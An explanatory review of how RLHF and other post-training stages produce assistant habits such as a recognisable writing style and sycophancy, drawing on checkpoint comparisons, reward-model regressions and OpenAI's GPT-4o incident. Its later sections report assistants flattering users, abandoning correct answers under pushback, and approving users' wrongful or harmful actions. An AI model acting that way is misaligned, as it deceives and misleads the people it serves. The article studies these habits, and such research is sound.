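# Behavioural signatures of RLHF and the idea of a helpfulness prior in language models

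## How assistants are trained and how a habit is traced to one stage

A large language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google turn these models into assistants like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini by training them further, in part on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. The resulting assistants share several habits: they write in a recognisable style, tend to agree with the user even when the facts do not support it (sycophancy), give a narrow range of opinions by default, and cooperate readily. Such a habit is a behavioural signature of a kind of training if it is measurable, recurs across prompts, and distinguishes models that had the training from models that did not.

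Assistants are trained in several stages, and a habit could have entered at any of them, although people usually attribute these habits to one stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The stage at which a habit entered matters to anyone who wants to remove it, and also matters for the more speculative idea that assistants have a "helpfulness prior", a strong default expectation of acting as a helpful assistant.

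### From text predictor to assistant

Training starts with a base model, which learns only to predict text, most of it from the web. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares a base model with an assistant built from it. Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B, given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", continues with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, an executive order and some calendar trivia, much as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B, the assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built from that model, responds to the same prompt with Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

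Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The model still learns to predict the next token, but the text is now example conversations in which an assistant answers a user, and the model learns to imitate them. After this stage it reliably answers questions.

To build a reward model, a developer has people read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second language model trains on many thousands of these choices until it can score any answer with a single number, called its reward. Most reward models follow the Bradley-Terry rule, under which the chance that a rater prefers an answer scoring d points above another is 1/(1 + e^(−d)). A gap of 2 points gives a chance of about 88%, and a gap of 0.1 gives about 52.5%.

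In the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF, the assistant writes answers to a large set of prompts and the reward model scores them. An algorithm, traditionally proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then changes the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely, while a penalty keeps the assistant close to its starting point. Unlike SFT, which trains the assistant on approved answers token by token, RLHF uses scores for whole answers and also teaches the assistant what to avoid.

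Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a later method, drops the separate reward model and trains the assistant directly on the rated pairs, with the aim of reaching the same optimum. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), also a later method, replaces the raters with automatic checks, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct. Post-training means all training after the base model, including all the methods above.

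### What "helpful" meant to the raters of 2022

A reward model learns only from its raters' choices, so the instructions they receive matter. In the best-documented early case, Anthropic hired workers on Mechanical Turk and Upwork to chat with models of 52 billion parameters (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). At each turn, a worker saw two responses and chose the more helpful and honest one. Anthropic largely let the workers decide what "helpful" meant. It told them that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to check facts, and they often preferred responses that contained dead web links. In a separate task, workers tried to provoke harmful responses and picked the more harmful of the two.

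The group was small and its judgements were noisy. At one point, about 20 workers produced about 80% of the data. When Anthropic's researchers judged a sample of the same pairs, they agreed with the workers about 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The training also skipped the separate SFT stage of the standard sequence. The models instead began with a lighter step that worked much like always including sample helpful dialogues in the prompt.

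Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same textbook, that a rater only has to prefer the chosen answer to the other one on screen, and both may be wrong. Raters' biases toward length, formatting and agreement can pass into the finished model this way. Lambert also notes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected them. Partly for that reason, outside researchers keep using Anthropic's preference pairs from 2022.

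### How a slight preference becomes a fixed habit

RLHF has a compact mathematical form. Training seeks the model that maximises

expected reward − (1/β) × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's distribution over answers has moved from the old one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the objective this way and give its well-known optimum. For each prompt,

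P(answer) = P₀(answer) × exp(β × reward) / Z

where P₀ is the starting model's probability for the answer and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Training multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales.

Beta (β) in these formulas is the inverse of the penalty's weight, so a larger beta means a harder push towards reward. Many papers use beta for the weight itself, which reverses the effect. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) follows that second convention and reports typical weights between 0.01 and 0.1, which correspond to betas between 10 and 100 in the notation above.

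Suppose two answers differ in reward by 0.1, which corresponds to raters preferring the higher-reward answer 52.5% of the time. The preferred answer's probability at the optimum then depends on its starting probability.

| Beta | Penalty weight | Preferred answer, starting at 50% | Preferred answer, starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 50 | 0.02 | 99.3% | 60% |

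At beta 1, a model that starts out equally likely to give either answer reproduces the split among the raters. At beta 50, it gives the preferred answer nearly every time, though the raters are as close to indifferent as before. When the raters' preference is clearer, ordinary settings are enough to produce this effect. Slocum and colleagues calculate that with an 80/20 split among raters and a weight of 0.1, the model gives the preferred answer 99.9999% of the time. An assistant's nearly unbreakable habit is therefore poor evidence that anybody felt strongly about it, since a preference too faint for a rater to notice could be enough to produce it.

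The last column of the table matters just as much, because the optimum multiplies the starting model's probabilities and so depends on what that model already does. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that, in the extreme case, an answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward. Shapira and colleagues show more generally that, for a habit an answer either has or lacks, the size of the shift scales with p(1 − p), where p is the habit's starting frequency. Habits that the starting model almost never or almost always shows therefore barely change unless the rewards differ greatly. In the standard sequence, the starting model is the SFT checkpoint, so RLHF reweights a mix of habits that SFT has already changed.

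Real training only approximates the optimum. Bai and colleagues used a penalty weight of 0.001 (a beta of 1,000), at which the formula would turn even a 0.1 gap in reward into near certainty. But the divergence in their runs typically stayed below 100, so the penalty subtracted less than 0.1 points of reward, and they suspected it might be unnecessary. In a run like that, the length of training presumably limits the change more than the penalty does. The table shows the direction of the pull and gives a sense of its strength, but it doesn't forecast how any particular assistant will behave.

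### Comparing checkpoints of one model

The formula explains how RLHF could produce a habit. To find out whether it did, researchers compare checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save after each training stage. They give the same prompts to the base, SFT and RLHF checkpoints of one model and look for the stage where the habit becomes much more common.

A memory task shows why the middle checkpoint is needed. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested four public checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The base model failed to recall the required item 194 times out of 400. Failures fell to 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO, and 48 after the final reinforcement learning. Someone who compared only the first and last checkpoints might have credited reinforcement learning with the improvement, although more than 90% of it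 came from SFT.

Comparisons between finished products are even weaker evidence of which stage produced a habit. ChatGPT and Claude differ in their base models, example answers, raters and much else, and their makers do not offer the matching base models. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) explains that among closed models, whether a model has had post-training is collinear with which model it is, so no analysis can separate their effects. The study's main tests therefore use the Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 families, which have public checkpoints for every stage.

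Open weights alone are not enough to trace a habit to one training stage. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) compares base and finished versions of Gemma, Ministral and Qwen models, whose makers have not fully disclosed their training recipes. The finished versions may combine SFT, preference training and RLVR in unknown proportions, and the paper calls each of them an "RL post-trained model".

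People often use the term "RLHF" loosely in this way. ChatGPT's success made RLHF famous, and according to Lambert, it accounted for much of the interest in post-training by early 2023. The term still covers several overlapping methods. Many papers that report an effect of "RLHF" have measured the combined effect of all the training between the base model and the finished assistant, so readers need to check which model was used as the starting point for comparison.

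Even a full set of checkpoints can't always show whether a training method caused a change, because each stage also brings new data. A jump at the DPO stage might come from the DPO pairs rather than the method. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) uses a more controlled design, training the same base models with SFT, DPO and a reinforcement learning method called GRPO in different orders and varying the data mix at the last stage. The earlier stages use a balanced mix so that the last one generally starts from a model without a strong leaning.

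Habits can also change in later stages of training. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked odd behaviours that Tülu 3 models had picked up from their SFT data. DPO and RLVR sometimes strengthened these behaviours and sometimes weakened them, with no pattern the researchers could predict, but the behaviours generally persisted.

### Stereotypes, truthfulness and privacy, stage by stage

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, applied the checkpoint test to four small open models: Llama-7B and three Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. All the training used Anthropic's pairs from 2022. In the SFT stage, the models imitated the chosen answers from about 100,000 pairs. The researchers then ran PPO and DPO separately from each SFT checkpoint, which gave them four versions of every model.

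Their headline figures count SFT as part of RLHF. Averaged over models and methods, agreement with stereotypes rose by 150%, truthfulness fell by 25% and leaks of private information rose by 12%. Split by stage, the results tell different stories:

- **Stereotyping.** The researchers showed each model 1,152 biased statements about 24 demographic groups and asked whether it agreed. The share of "Yes" answers went from under 0.4 to over 0.8, and most of the rise came with SFT.
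- **Truthfulness.** Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, also fell mostly at the SFT stage.
- **Privacy.** The researchers gave the model personal details, told it to keep them private, and then asked for them. Here the increase in leaks came mainly from PPO and DPO.

On two of the three measures, then, "RLHF made it worse" is largely a statement about SFT.

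The study's toxicity results suggest that the same dataset can push a model in different directions at different stages of training. An automatic detector rated 5.7% of the chosen answers as highly toxic, against 8.6% of the rejected ones. SFT uses only the chosen answers, so the model learns to imitate whatever toxicity they contain. PPO and DPO use the difference between the chosen and rejected answers, which tends to favour the less toxic one. As expected, toxicity rose slightly after SFT and fell again after PPO and DPO, but the changes were small enough to be noise.

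The stereotyping result may not be specifically about stereotypes. The study also included an ethics test, in which the model had to say whether an action was morally wrong. All 983 actions were wrong, so "Yes" was always correct, and the error rate fell from 56.8% to 38.3% after PPO and 40.3% after DPO. A model that had only become more likely to say yes would look more prejudiced on the first test and more ethical on the second. Li and colleagues suggest that a growing tendency to agree with users explains the stereotyping score.

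The SFT data were also unusual. They consisted of the preferred responses from preference pairs, and some of these responses were toxic or evasive. Many developers would instead use answers prepared for imitation. A different SFT dataset might change how much of the effect is attributed to each training stage. Li and colleagues expect similar trends in models with more than 7 billion parameters, but they did not test any.

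### From the habit back to the data

Comparing checkpoints shows at which stage a habit appeared, but not what in the data produced it. Li and colleagues made a first attempt to find out by estimating how much each training example contributed to each change in behaviour. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average contribution to privacy leaks in Pythia-6.9B was 0.040 for the SFT stage, 0.088 for PPO and 0.124 for DPO. The three stages ranked in the same order in the checkpoint results.

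Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, examined the reward model instead. They took two versions of an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project, one from before training on Anthropic's pairs and one from after. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the answers in the 160,800 pairs for 19 yes-or-no features. Two were the intended targets, helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17, among them eloquence and positive sentiment, were things a reward model might come to favour by accident. The researchers then ran a regression:

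reward = constant for the prompt + sum of (coefficient × feature) + error

Each coefficient estimates how many points a feature adds when the other features stay the same. Training on Anthropic's pairs raised the coefficient for harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09, as Anthropic intended when it collected them. The coefficient for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81, so the pairs weakened a preference that came from the model's earlier training but didn't remove it. The remaining 0.81 is eight times the reward gap in the worked example. If a developer trained an assistant against this reward model at beta 10, the optimal assistant would choose the more eloquent of two otherwise equal answers 99.97% of the time, up from 50%.

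The reward model also departed from its raters' choices, scoring the rejected answer higher in 26% of the pairs even after training. But on the pairs that both versions got "wrong", GPT-4 Turbo chose the same answer as the human raters only 34% of the time. So some of the error is probably in the human labels, which fits the modest agreement Bai and colleagues found between their workers and themselves.

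Revel and colleagues did not train an assistant against the reward model, so they could only infer the last step, from reward to habit. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tested that step with DPO in *Anatomy of Post-Training*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci, an open dataset from the OLMo project, first with SFT and then with DPO, and used the DPO pairs to predict what DPO would change. Their main tool was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many features that tend to match recognisable concepts.

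The researchers ran the autoencoder over the chosen and rejected answers, grouped the features that fire together, and sorted the answer pairs into clusters by topic. Within each cluster, they measured how much more strongly each group of features was associated with chosen answers than in the rest of the data. They made this comparison because, if chosen answers were longer, almost any feature could look preferred. Finally, they sampled answers from the SFT and DPO checkpoints and compared the actual change with the prediction.

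The fit was close for changes across the whole dataset, with an R² of 0.9 (1 would be perfect). It was weaker for changes tied to particular kinds of prompt, with an R² of 0.58, which is unsurprising because such a cluster often makes up about 0.1% of the data. The prompts for this check came from Dolci, so the figures may overstate how well the method works beyond its training data.

The preference pairs favoured compliance with unsafe requests and, as predicted, the DPO checkpoint refused fewer harmful requests than the SFT checkpoint. It also refused fewer harmless ones. DPO's effect on sycophancy depended on the topic. On general tests, the SFT model already scored high and DPO changed little, but on speculative physics questions DPO made the answers more flattering. A single label like "sycophancy" can therefore cover habits with different origins.

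An accurate forecast does not prove that the pairs caused the habit, so Bhalla and colleagues tested this by changing the training data. They added mentions of goblins by rewriting the answers to 5% of the SFT prompts and making new DPO pairs for 5% of the DPO prompts. The trained model then mentioned goblins in half of its answers on a standard set of benchmarks. Removing a habit was harder. After they filtered out DPO pairs that rewarded fan fiction on questionable themes, DPO still made such stories more common. The SFT data contained a much larger cluster of them. Bhalla and colleagues argue that SFT introduced the behaviour and related DPO pairs then amplified it, so a habit like this may not trace to a single stage. Such amplification would be expected if preference training multiplies whatever the starting model already does.

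## Writing style

Readers recognise the prose of AI assistants by its polish, hedges, headings, bulleted lists, and characteristic words such as "delve". The style could come from pretraining text, the example answers in SFT, or preference training. Writers often attribute it to RLHF without testing that explanation. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), a paper on the "not X, but Y" construction, calls RLHF "probably the decisive" source but acknowledges that this is an inference, because its measurements include no base model. Four other studies from 2026 include base models but reach conflicting conclusions.

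### One opening, two continuations

In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave base models and their post-trained counterparts the same 500 human-written openings and compared the continuations with what the human author had written next. The openings came in equal numbers from scientific abstracts, short fiction, opinion pieces, college essays and news articles. The researchers kept only continuations within 20% of the human text's length, so that length could not explain any differences.

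Their first measure was overlap with existing human text. For each word in a continuation, they found the longest run of words starting there that also appears verbatim in a reference collection of about 600 billion tokens, nearly all from before 2023. In news articles, the average run was 11.7 words for the human originals, 7.8 for base models and 5.3 for post-trained models. The order was the same for all five kinds of text, although base and post-trained models were close in opinion pieces, at 5.1 and 4.8. The collection includes some of the sites that supplied the openings, which inflates the human figure. Some of the base models' overlap may also come from memorised originals.

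For their second measure, which doesn't depend on matching phrases, Anand and colleagues ran the continuations through AI-text detectors. Pangram, the most accurate, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' continuations and 9.2% of the base models'. GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. Since machines wrote both sets, these detectors must be responding mostly to something that post-training adds. Only Fast-DetectGPT failed to flag the post-trained text more often, and it also wrongly flagged a lot of human text.

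Part of the gap comes from the prompts. The base models received raw text to continue, while the post-trained models received a chat message asking for, say, a news article that began with the given words. That request alone could prompt a more formal style. When the researchers gave raw text to both models in three of the pairs, the post-trained model's detection rate was still higher, by 89.9 percentage points for Gemma-2-9B, 50.7 for Llama-3.1-8B and 30.8 for Qwen2.5-7B. The prompt format may explain more than half of Qwen's original gap.

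### Removing the style from inside the model

Anand and colleagues then looked for the style in the models' internal activity. As a model processes text, it passes a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, from layer to layer. Earlier research had found that a single direction in this space controls whether a model refuses a request. The researchers tested whether something similar holds for style, in four steps:

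1. They had the base and post-trained models continue 25 openings and, at each layer, averaged each model's activity over all the tokens it generated.
2. They subtracted the base model's average from the post-trained model's and scaled the result to length 1. This gave one candidate direction, v, per layer.
3. While the post-trained model was writing, they removed the part of its activity x that lay along v, replacing x with x − (x · v)v.
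4. They tried the candidates in turn, kept the one that lowered Pangram's detection rate most, and tested it on 500 new openings.

In seven of the 11 models, Pangram's detection rate fell by 73 to 98 points. (The paper's text gives eight, but its table shows seven.) Gemma-2-9B went from 100% to 2%. The rate fell by 36 points for Mistral-7B, by 10 for the smallest Qwen model, and by only about 6 for Tülu 3 and OLMo 3. As a control, removing random directions from four of the models lowered the rate by 1.6 points at most. So in most of these models, one direction has a specific causal role in what Pangram detects.

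That direction accounts for only part of the style. When the researchers removed it from Llama-3.1-8B, Pangram flagged 30% of the output, but the detectors Originality.ai and Binoculars still flagged 84% and 75%. When they used Binoculars to choose the direction instead, Binoculars flagged none of the output, while Pangram flagged 79%. Different detectors evidently respond to different traits, and what readers perceive as a single AI style is probably a combination of several habits.

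The removal also reduced quality somewhat. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, scored the altered text about three-quarters of a point below the models' normal output on five-point scales for fluency and relevance, though still above the base models' text. Many altered passages were just plainer, without headings and stock phrases, but others were clumsy. An essay on Chinese values by the altered Llama model, for example, included phrases like "that's change". Some of the fall in detection may therefore come from clumsy prose, which looks less like an assistant's.

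### Which part of post-training?

To trace the style to a stage, Anand and colleagues repeated the removal on the public checkpoints of Tülu 3 and OLMo 3. For Tülu 3, Pangram's detection rate fell by these numbers of points:

| Kind of text | SFT checkpoint | DPO checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| College essays | 51.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Creative fiction | 56.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| News articles | 12.3 | 12.0 | 28.3 |
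| Opinion pieces | 36.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Scientific abstracts | 59.1 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

The researchers take this as a sign that SFT introduces the most stable part of the style. But the table measures how much of the style can be removed using one direction, not how much there is. In the main test, Pangram flagged 99% of the finished Tülu model's text before the removal and 93% after it, so the zeros in the table don't mean the style is absent. Later training may have made the style harder to remove this way.

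The figures do support a more modest conclusion, that much of Tülu's recognisable style was present before any preference training. A detection rate can't fall by more than its starting value, so Pangram must have flagged at least 59% of the SFT checkpoint's abstracts, 56% of its fiction and 51% of its essays, compared with an average of 9% for base models. The OLMo 3 figures don't support the same conclusion, because at its SFT checkpoint the removal raised Pangram's rate for four of the five kinds of text.

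Preference training also seems to add to the style. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, had four checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model continue stories from *The New Yorker*, and measured how far the style of each set of continuations was from the human originals. The distance was 0.25 for the base model, 0.41 after SFT, 0.53 after DPO and 0.52 after RLVR. The base model received raw text and the later checkpoints a chat prompt, so the prompt may explain some of the increase after SFT. The prompt stayed the same between SFT and DPO, which makes that increase the best evidence among these studies that preference training itself changes style, although it covers one model family and can't separate the effect of the DPO method from that of the DPO data.

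### The case against post-training as the cause

*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) concludes the opposite, that alignment training does not cause the AI voice. The study covers 17 models, including four small ones that Mahapatra trained to test a remedy. The other 13 each wrote 1,000 answers to a set of 15 essay prompts. Mahapatra counted 24 features in the answers, including headings, semicolons and "delve into", and divided each count by the feature's frequency in a large sample of human text. On average, headings were 169 times as common as in the human sample and "in conclusion" was 50 times as common, while semicolons were only 3% as common.

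The argument about training relies on four pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. The table gives each model's average across the 24 ratios, where 1 is the human rate.

| Pair | Base model | Instruction-tuned model | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | 0.46 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Mahapatra takes this as evidence of no effect. But the average rose in three of the four pairs, and in OLMo it rose thirteenfold. A single feature can dominate an average of 24 ratios, and headings alone account for more than four-fifths of OLMo's average of 104.6. An ordinary paired t-test on 24 features could easily miss a real effect, because a change in only one feature gives a p-value of about 0.33 however large the change is.

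The heading figure is also fragile, because it depends heavily on the comparison text. Mahapatra compared the OLMo models with a sample of Dolma, OLMo's own training data, and the other models with a different collection, the Pile. Headings are about 800 times rarer in the Dolma sample than in the Pile. Measured against the Pile, OLMo's instruction-tuned model would use headings about 2.6 times as often as people do, instead of about 2,100 times.

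The pairs can't separate SFT from RLHF either, because none includes an SFT checkpoint. Mahapatra describes the two Llama pairs as "additionally RLHF-tuned" and says they isolate the effect, but comparing Llama with OLMo or Mistral also changes the base model, the data and the rest of the recipe. The labels are also doubtful. Meta's preference method for Llama 3 was DPO, as Juzek and Ward (2025) point out in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, and the 7B version of OLMo 2 went through DPO and reinforcement learning after SFT. The Mistral pair compares version 0.3 of the base model with version 0.2 of the instruction-tuned model. This design therefore could not test Mahapatra's claim that the effects "do not worsen under RLHF".

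Mahapatra's alternative explanation, "context shift", still accounts for some of the difference between assistant writing and average human text, because the two samples differ in genre. All the prompts ask for expository essays, which contain more headings and more uses of "in conclusion" than the average web page, whoever writes them. Anand and colleagues largely avoid this problem by comparing each model continuation with the human continuation of the same opening.

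Some of the habits also appear in base models. The Llama 3.1 8B base model used "delve into" 178 times as often as the human sample, the highest rate of all 13 models. The essay prompts might explain this, but the model could also have learned the phrase from assistants' writing in its training text. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) warns that training on other models' output can't be ruled out for recent base models such as Llama and Mistral. Pythia-410M, whose training text predates ChatGPT, averaged only 1.1 on Mahapatra's measure. The difference is consistent with contamination but doesn't prove it, since Pythia is also far smaller and its own training text served as the baseline. If contamination is common, comparisons between base and post-trained models will understate how much of the style post-training originally created.

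### The em dash

The em dash is the best-known sign of AI writing. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) asked 12 assistants for 1,000-word essays on everyday topics, usually ten essays per model. Freeburg then repeated the request with an instruction to write flowing prose without markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold type. The table gives em dashes per 1,000 words for some of the models.

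| Writer | No restriction | Told to avoid markdown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 0 |
| Human essayists | 3.23 | – |

The human figure is an average over eight published essays, whose individual figures ranged from 0.33 to 17.12. Even GPT-4.1 falls within that range, and the Llama models use fewer em dashes than any of the human writers. Only some assistants use the em dash heavily, so its absence is weak evidence that a person wrote a text.

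Freeburg traces models' use of em dashes to their training text. Much of the web's well-structured writing is in markdown, where dashes mark boundaries between items and sections. A model trained on it learns to mark boundaries with dashes, and when it has to write plain prose, the em dash is the only such mark still acceptable. Post-training then strengthens or weakens the tendency. All 12 models presumably learned from similar text, yet their em dash rates differ enormously, so Freeburg concludes that "RLHF is the variable that determines the outcome."

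That conclusion goes well beyond the data. Most of these developers don't disclose their training text, which may differ in its share of books, code or journalism. Their SFT examples, reward models and default instructions differ too. Freeburg concedes this later in the paper, using "RLHF" as shorthand for the combined effect of all these decisions. The evidence therefore shows only that something differs between developers. The fall from 10.62 to 1.43 between two OpenAI models can't be attributed to RLHF alone either, because the models differ in other ways. Freeburg also cites a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledging that the company had adjusted ChatGPT's use of em dashes in response to user preference. Developers can evidently control the habit, but the post doesn't identify a training stage.

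In the only direct comparison with a base model, Llama 3.1 8B produced 0.49 em dashes per 1,000 words before post-training and none after. The base model's rate comes from four dashes in 8,186 words, which could all have been in one essay. The zero is more reliable, since the post-trained model also produced none in roughly 20,000 words of the main experiment. Meta's post-training did not make em dashes more common, and the comparison can't explain why GPT-4.1 uses so many.

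A better test would compare a model that uses many em dashes with its own base model. Freeburg writes that the base weights of such models are not public, but DeepSeek did release a base version of V3. That comparison would show whether post-training raised the rate, though not at which stage. It also would not settle the markdown theory because, as Freeburg acknowledges, the theory can explain a high rate as amplification and a low one as suppression.

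### Can a preference for words create a style?

If RLHF shapes word choice, raters should prefer the words that assistants overuse. To test this, Juzek and Ward had the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.2 3B complete scientific abstracts, and listed the words that the post-trained version used more. "Nuanced", for example, rose from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words. They then recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, to approximate the workforce that rates answers for AI companies. Participants chose between two abstracts of similar length and content, one of which contained more of the listed words.

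Participants chose the abstract with more of those words 52.4% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, that corresponds to a reward gap of just under 0.1, about the same as in the previous section's worked example, where a penalty weight of 0.02 raised the preferred answer's probability from 50% to 99.3%. So a preference this weak could in principle produce a very noticeable style.

It is less certain that the preference exists. Juzek and Ward's main test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent and finds a significant result. Their second analysis allows for differences between participants and between abstracts, and its figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 points, which puts 52.4% only one and a half standard errors above an even split. Participants also chose the richer abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", the word with the largest increase, which is the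 reverse of what the theory predicts. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have become conspicuous enough to put readers off.

A case from OpenAI shows more directly that a reward can create a verbal habit. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the habit to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its uses of "goblin". During training, mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy instructions, although the reward applied only to samples with them.

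OpenAI doesn't describe the Nerdy reward as a general model of human preferences, so this is evidence about reinforcement learning more than about raters' taste. It also complicates the search for the training stage responsible for a habit. OpenAI later found many mentions of goblins in the SFT data for GPT-5.5, which it attributes to developers reusing answers from reinforcement learning as SFT examples. Comparing checkpoints of such a model would make SFT look like the source of a habit that an earlier model had learned from a reward. The style that Tülu 3 shows after SFT could have a similar history if its example answers came from other assistants.

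There is therefore strong evidence that post-training as a whole makes prose more recognisably artificial in the open models that researchers have compared with their base versions. RLHF's contribution remains unproved. SFT can produce much of the style without RLHF, and the clearest evidence that preference training adds to it comes from DPO in a single model family. To measure RLHF's contribution, researchers would need to run SFT on examples written entirely by people, then train one copy of the resulting model on raters' preferences and another on the same prompts with the preferences randomly shuffled.

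## Agreement with the user

Sycophancy has a better-documented link to human preferences than prose style does. Raters sometimes choose an answer because it agrees with the person asking. A reward model trained on their choices learns to score agreement highly, and RLHF then makes agreement more common. There is evidence for each step, but supervised fine-tuning can also produce sycophancy. Whether a current model gives way to the user also depends heavily on its ability to check the user's claims.

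### From raters' choices to a model's habit

Agreement is often the right response, because users are often right. It becomes a problem when a reward model rewards agreement whether or not the user is right. This is likely when raters don't check facts, because a rater who doesn't know that the user is mistaken has no reason to mark down an answer that repeats the mistake.

Shapira and colleagues showed that RLHF amplifies agreement whenever agreeing answers score higher on average than answers that correct the user, even if only slightly. Suppose a model goes along with a user's mistake 30% of the time, and the reward model scores agreement 0.1 points higher. The optimal model then agrees 54% of the time at a penalty weight of 0.1, and 98% of the time at a weight of 0.02.

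The early evidence for this explanation was mixed. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022) tested models with simulated users who gave a short biography, for example as a liberal or a conservative, and then asked a multiple-choice question about politics, philosophy or AI research. It measured how often the model picked the answer that such a person would favour. Larger models did so more often, but the amount of RLHF made little difference, and models without any RLHF matched the user's views about as often as the rest. Perez and colleagues suggested that models pick this up from web discussions, where people often talk to others who share their views. The results therefore suggest that RLHF failed to remove an existing habit, rather than that it created one.

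Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in the free-text answers of five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. For example, the assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it, and gave up correct answers when the user doubted them. In Anthropic's preference data, matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer the rater had chosen. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Optimising answers against a reward model increased some forms of sycophancy but not others.

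### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, which OpenAI began releasing on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished releasing the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that this behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the model's system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

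OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update to GPT-4o added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably made the shift towards sycophancy larger. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. An earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

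This account is valuable because OpenAI could inspect the training, but the company calls it an early assessment. The account includes no results from retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would be the obvious way to test the explanation. If the explanation is right, it is evidence against treating reinforcement learning as a uniform cause of sycophancy, because one reward signal restrained sycophancy while another encouraged it, and the outcome depended on their relative weights.

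OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and its standard evaluations looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because the small group of users who tried it liked it. The same kind of immediate approval may have helped cause the sycophancy during training.

### How often assistants approve, compared with people

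Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed that the tendency extends beyond one faulty update. Their paper in *Science*, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, covers 11 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen. Most earlier work had tested whether models agreed with false statements. Cheng and colleagues measured whether models approved of what users had done, where sycophancy is harder to detect because there are no correct answers to check against.

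The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes a study that tested language models on three sets of prompts. On 3,027 general requests for advice, the models approved of the user's actions 48% more often than people did. The second set was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers judge who was in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The third set was 6,560 descriptions of potentially harmful actions, such as forging a signature, and the models approved of 47%.

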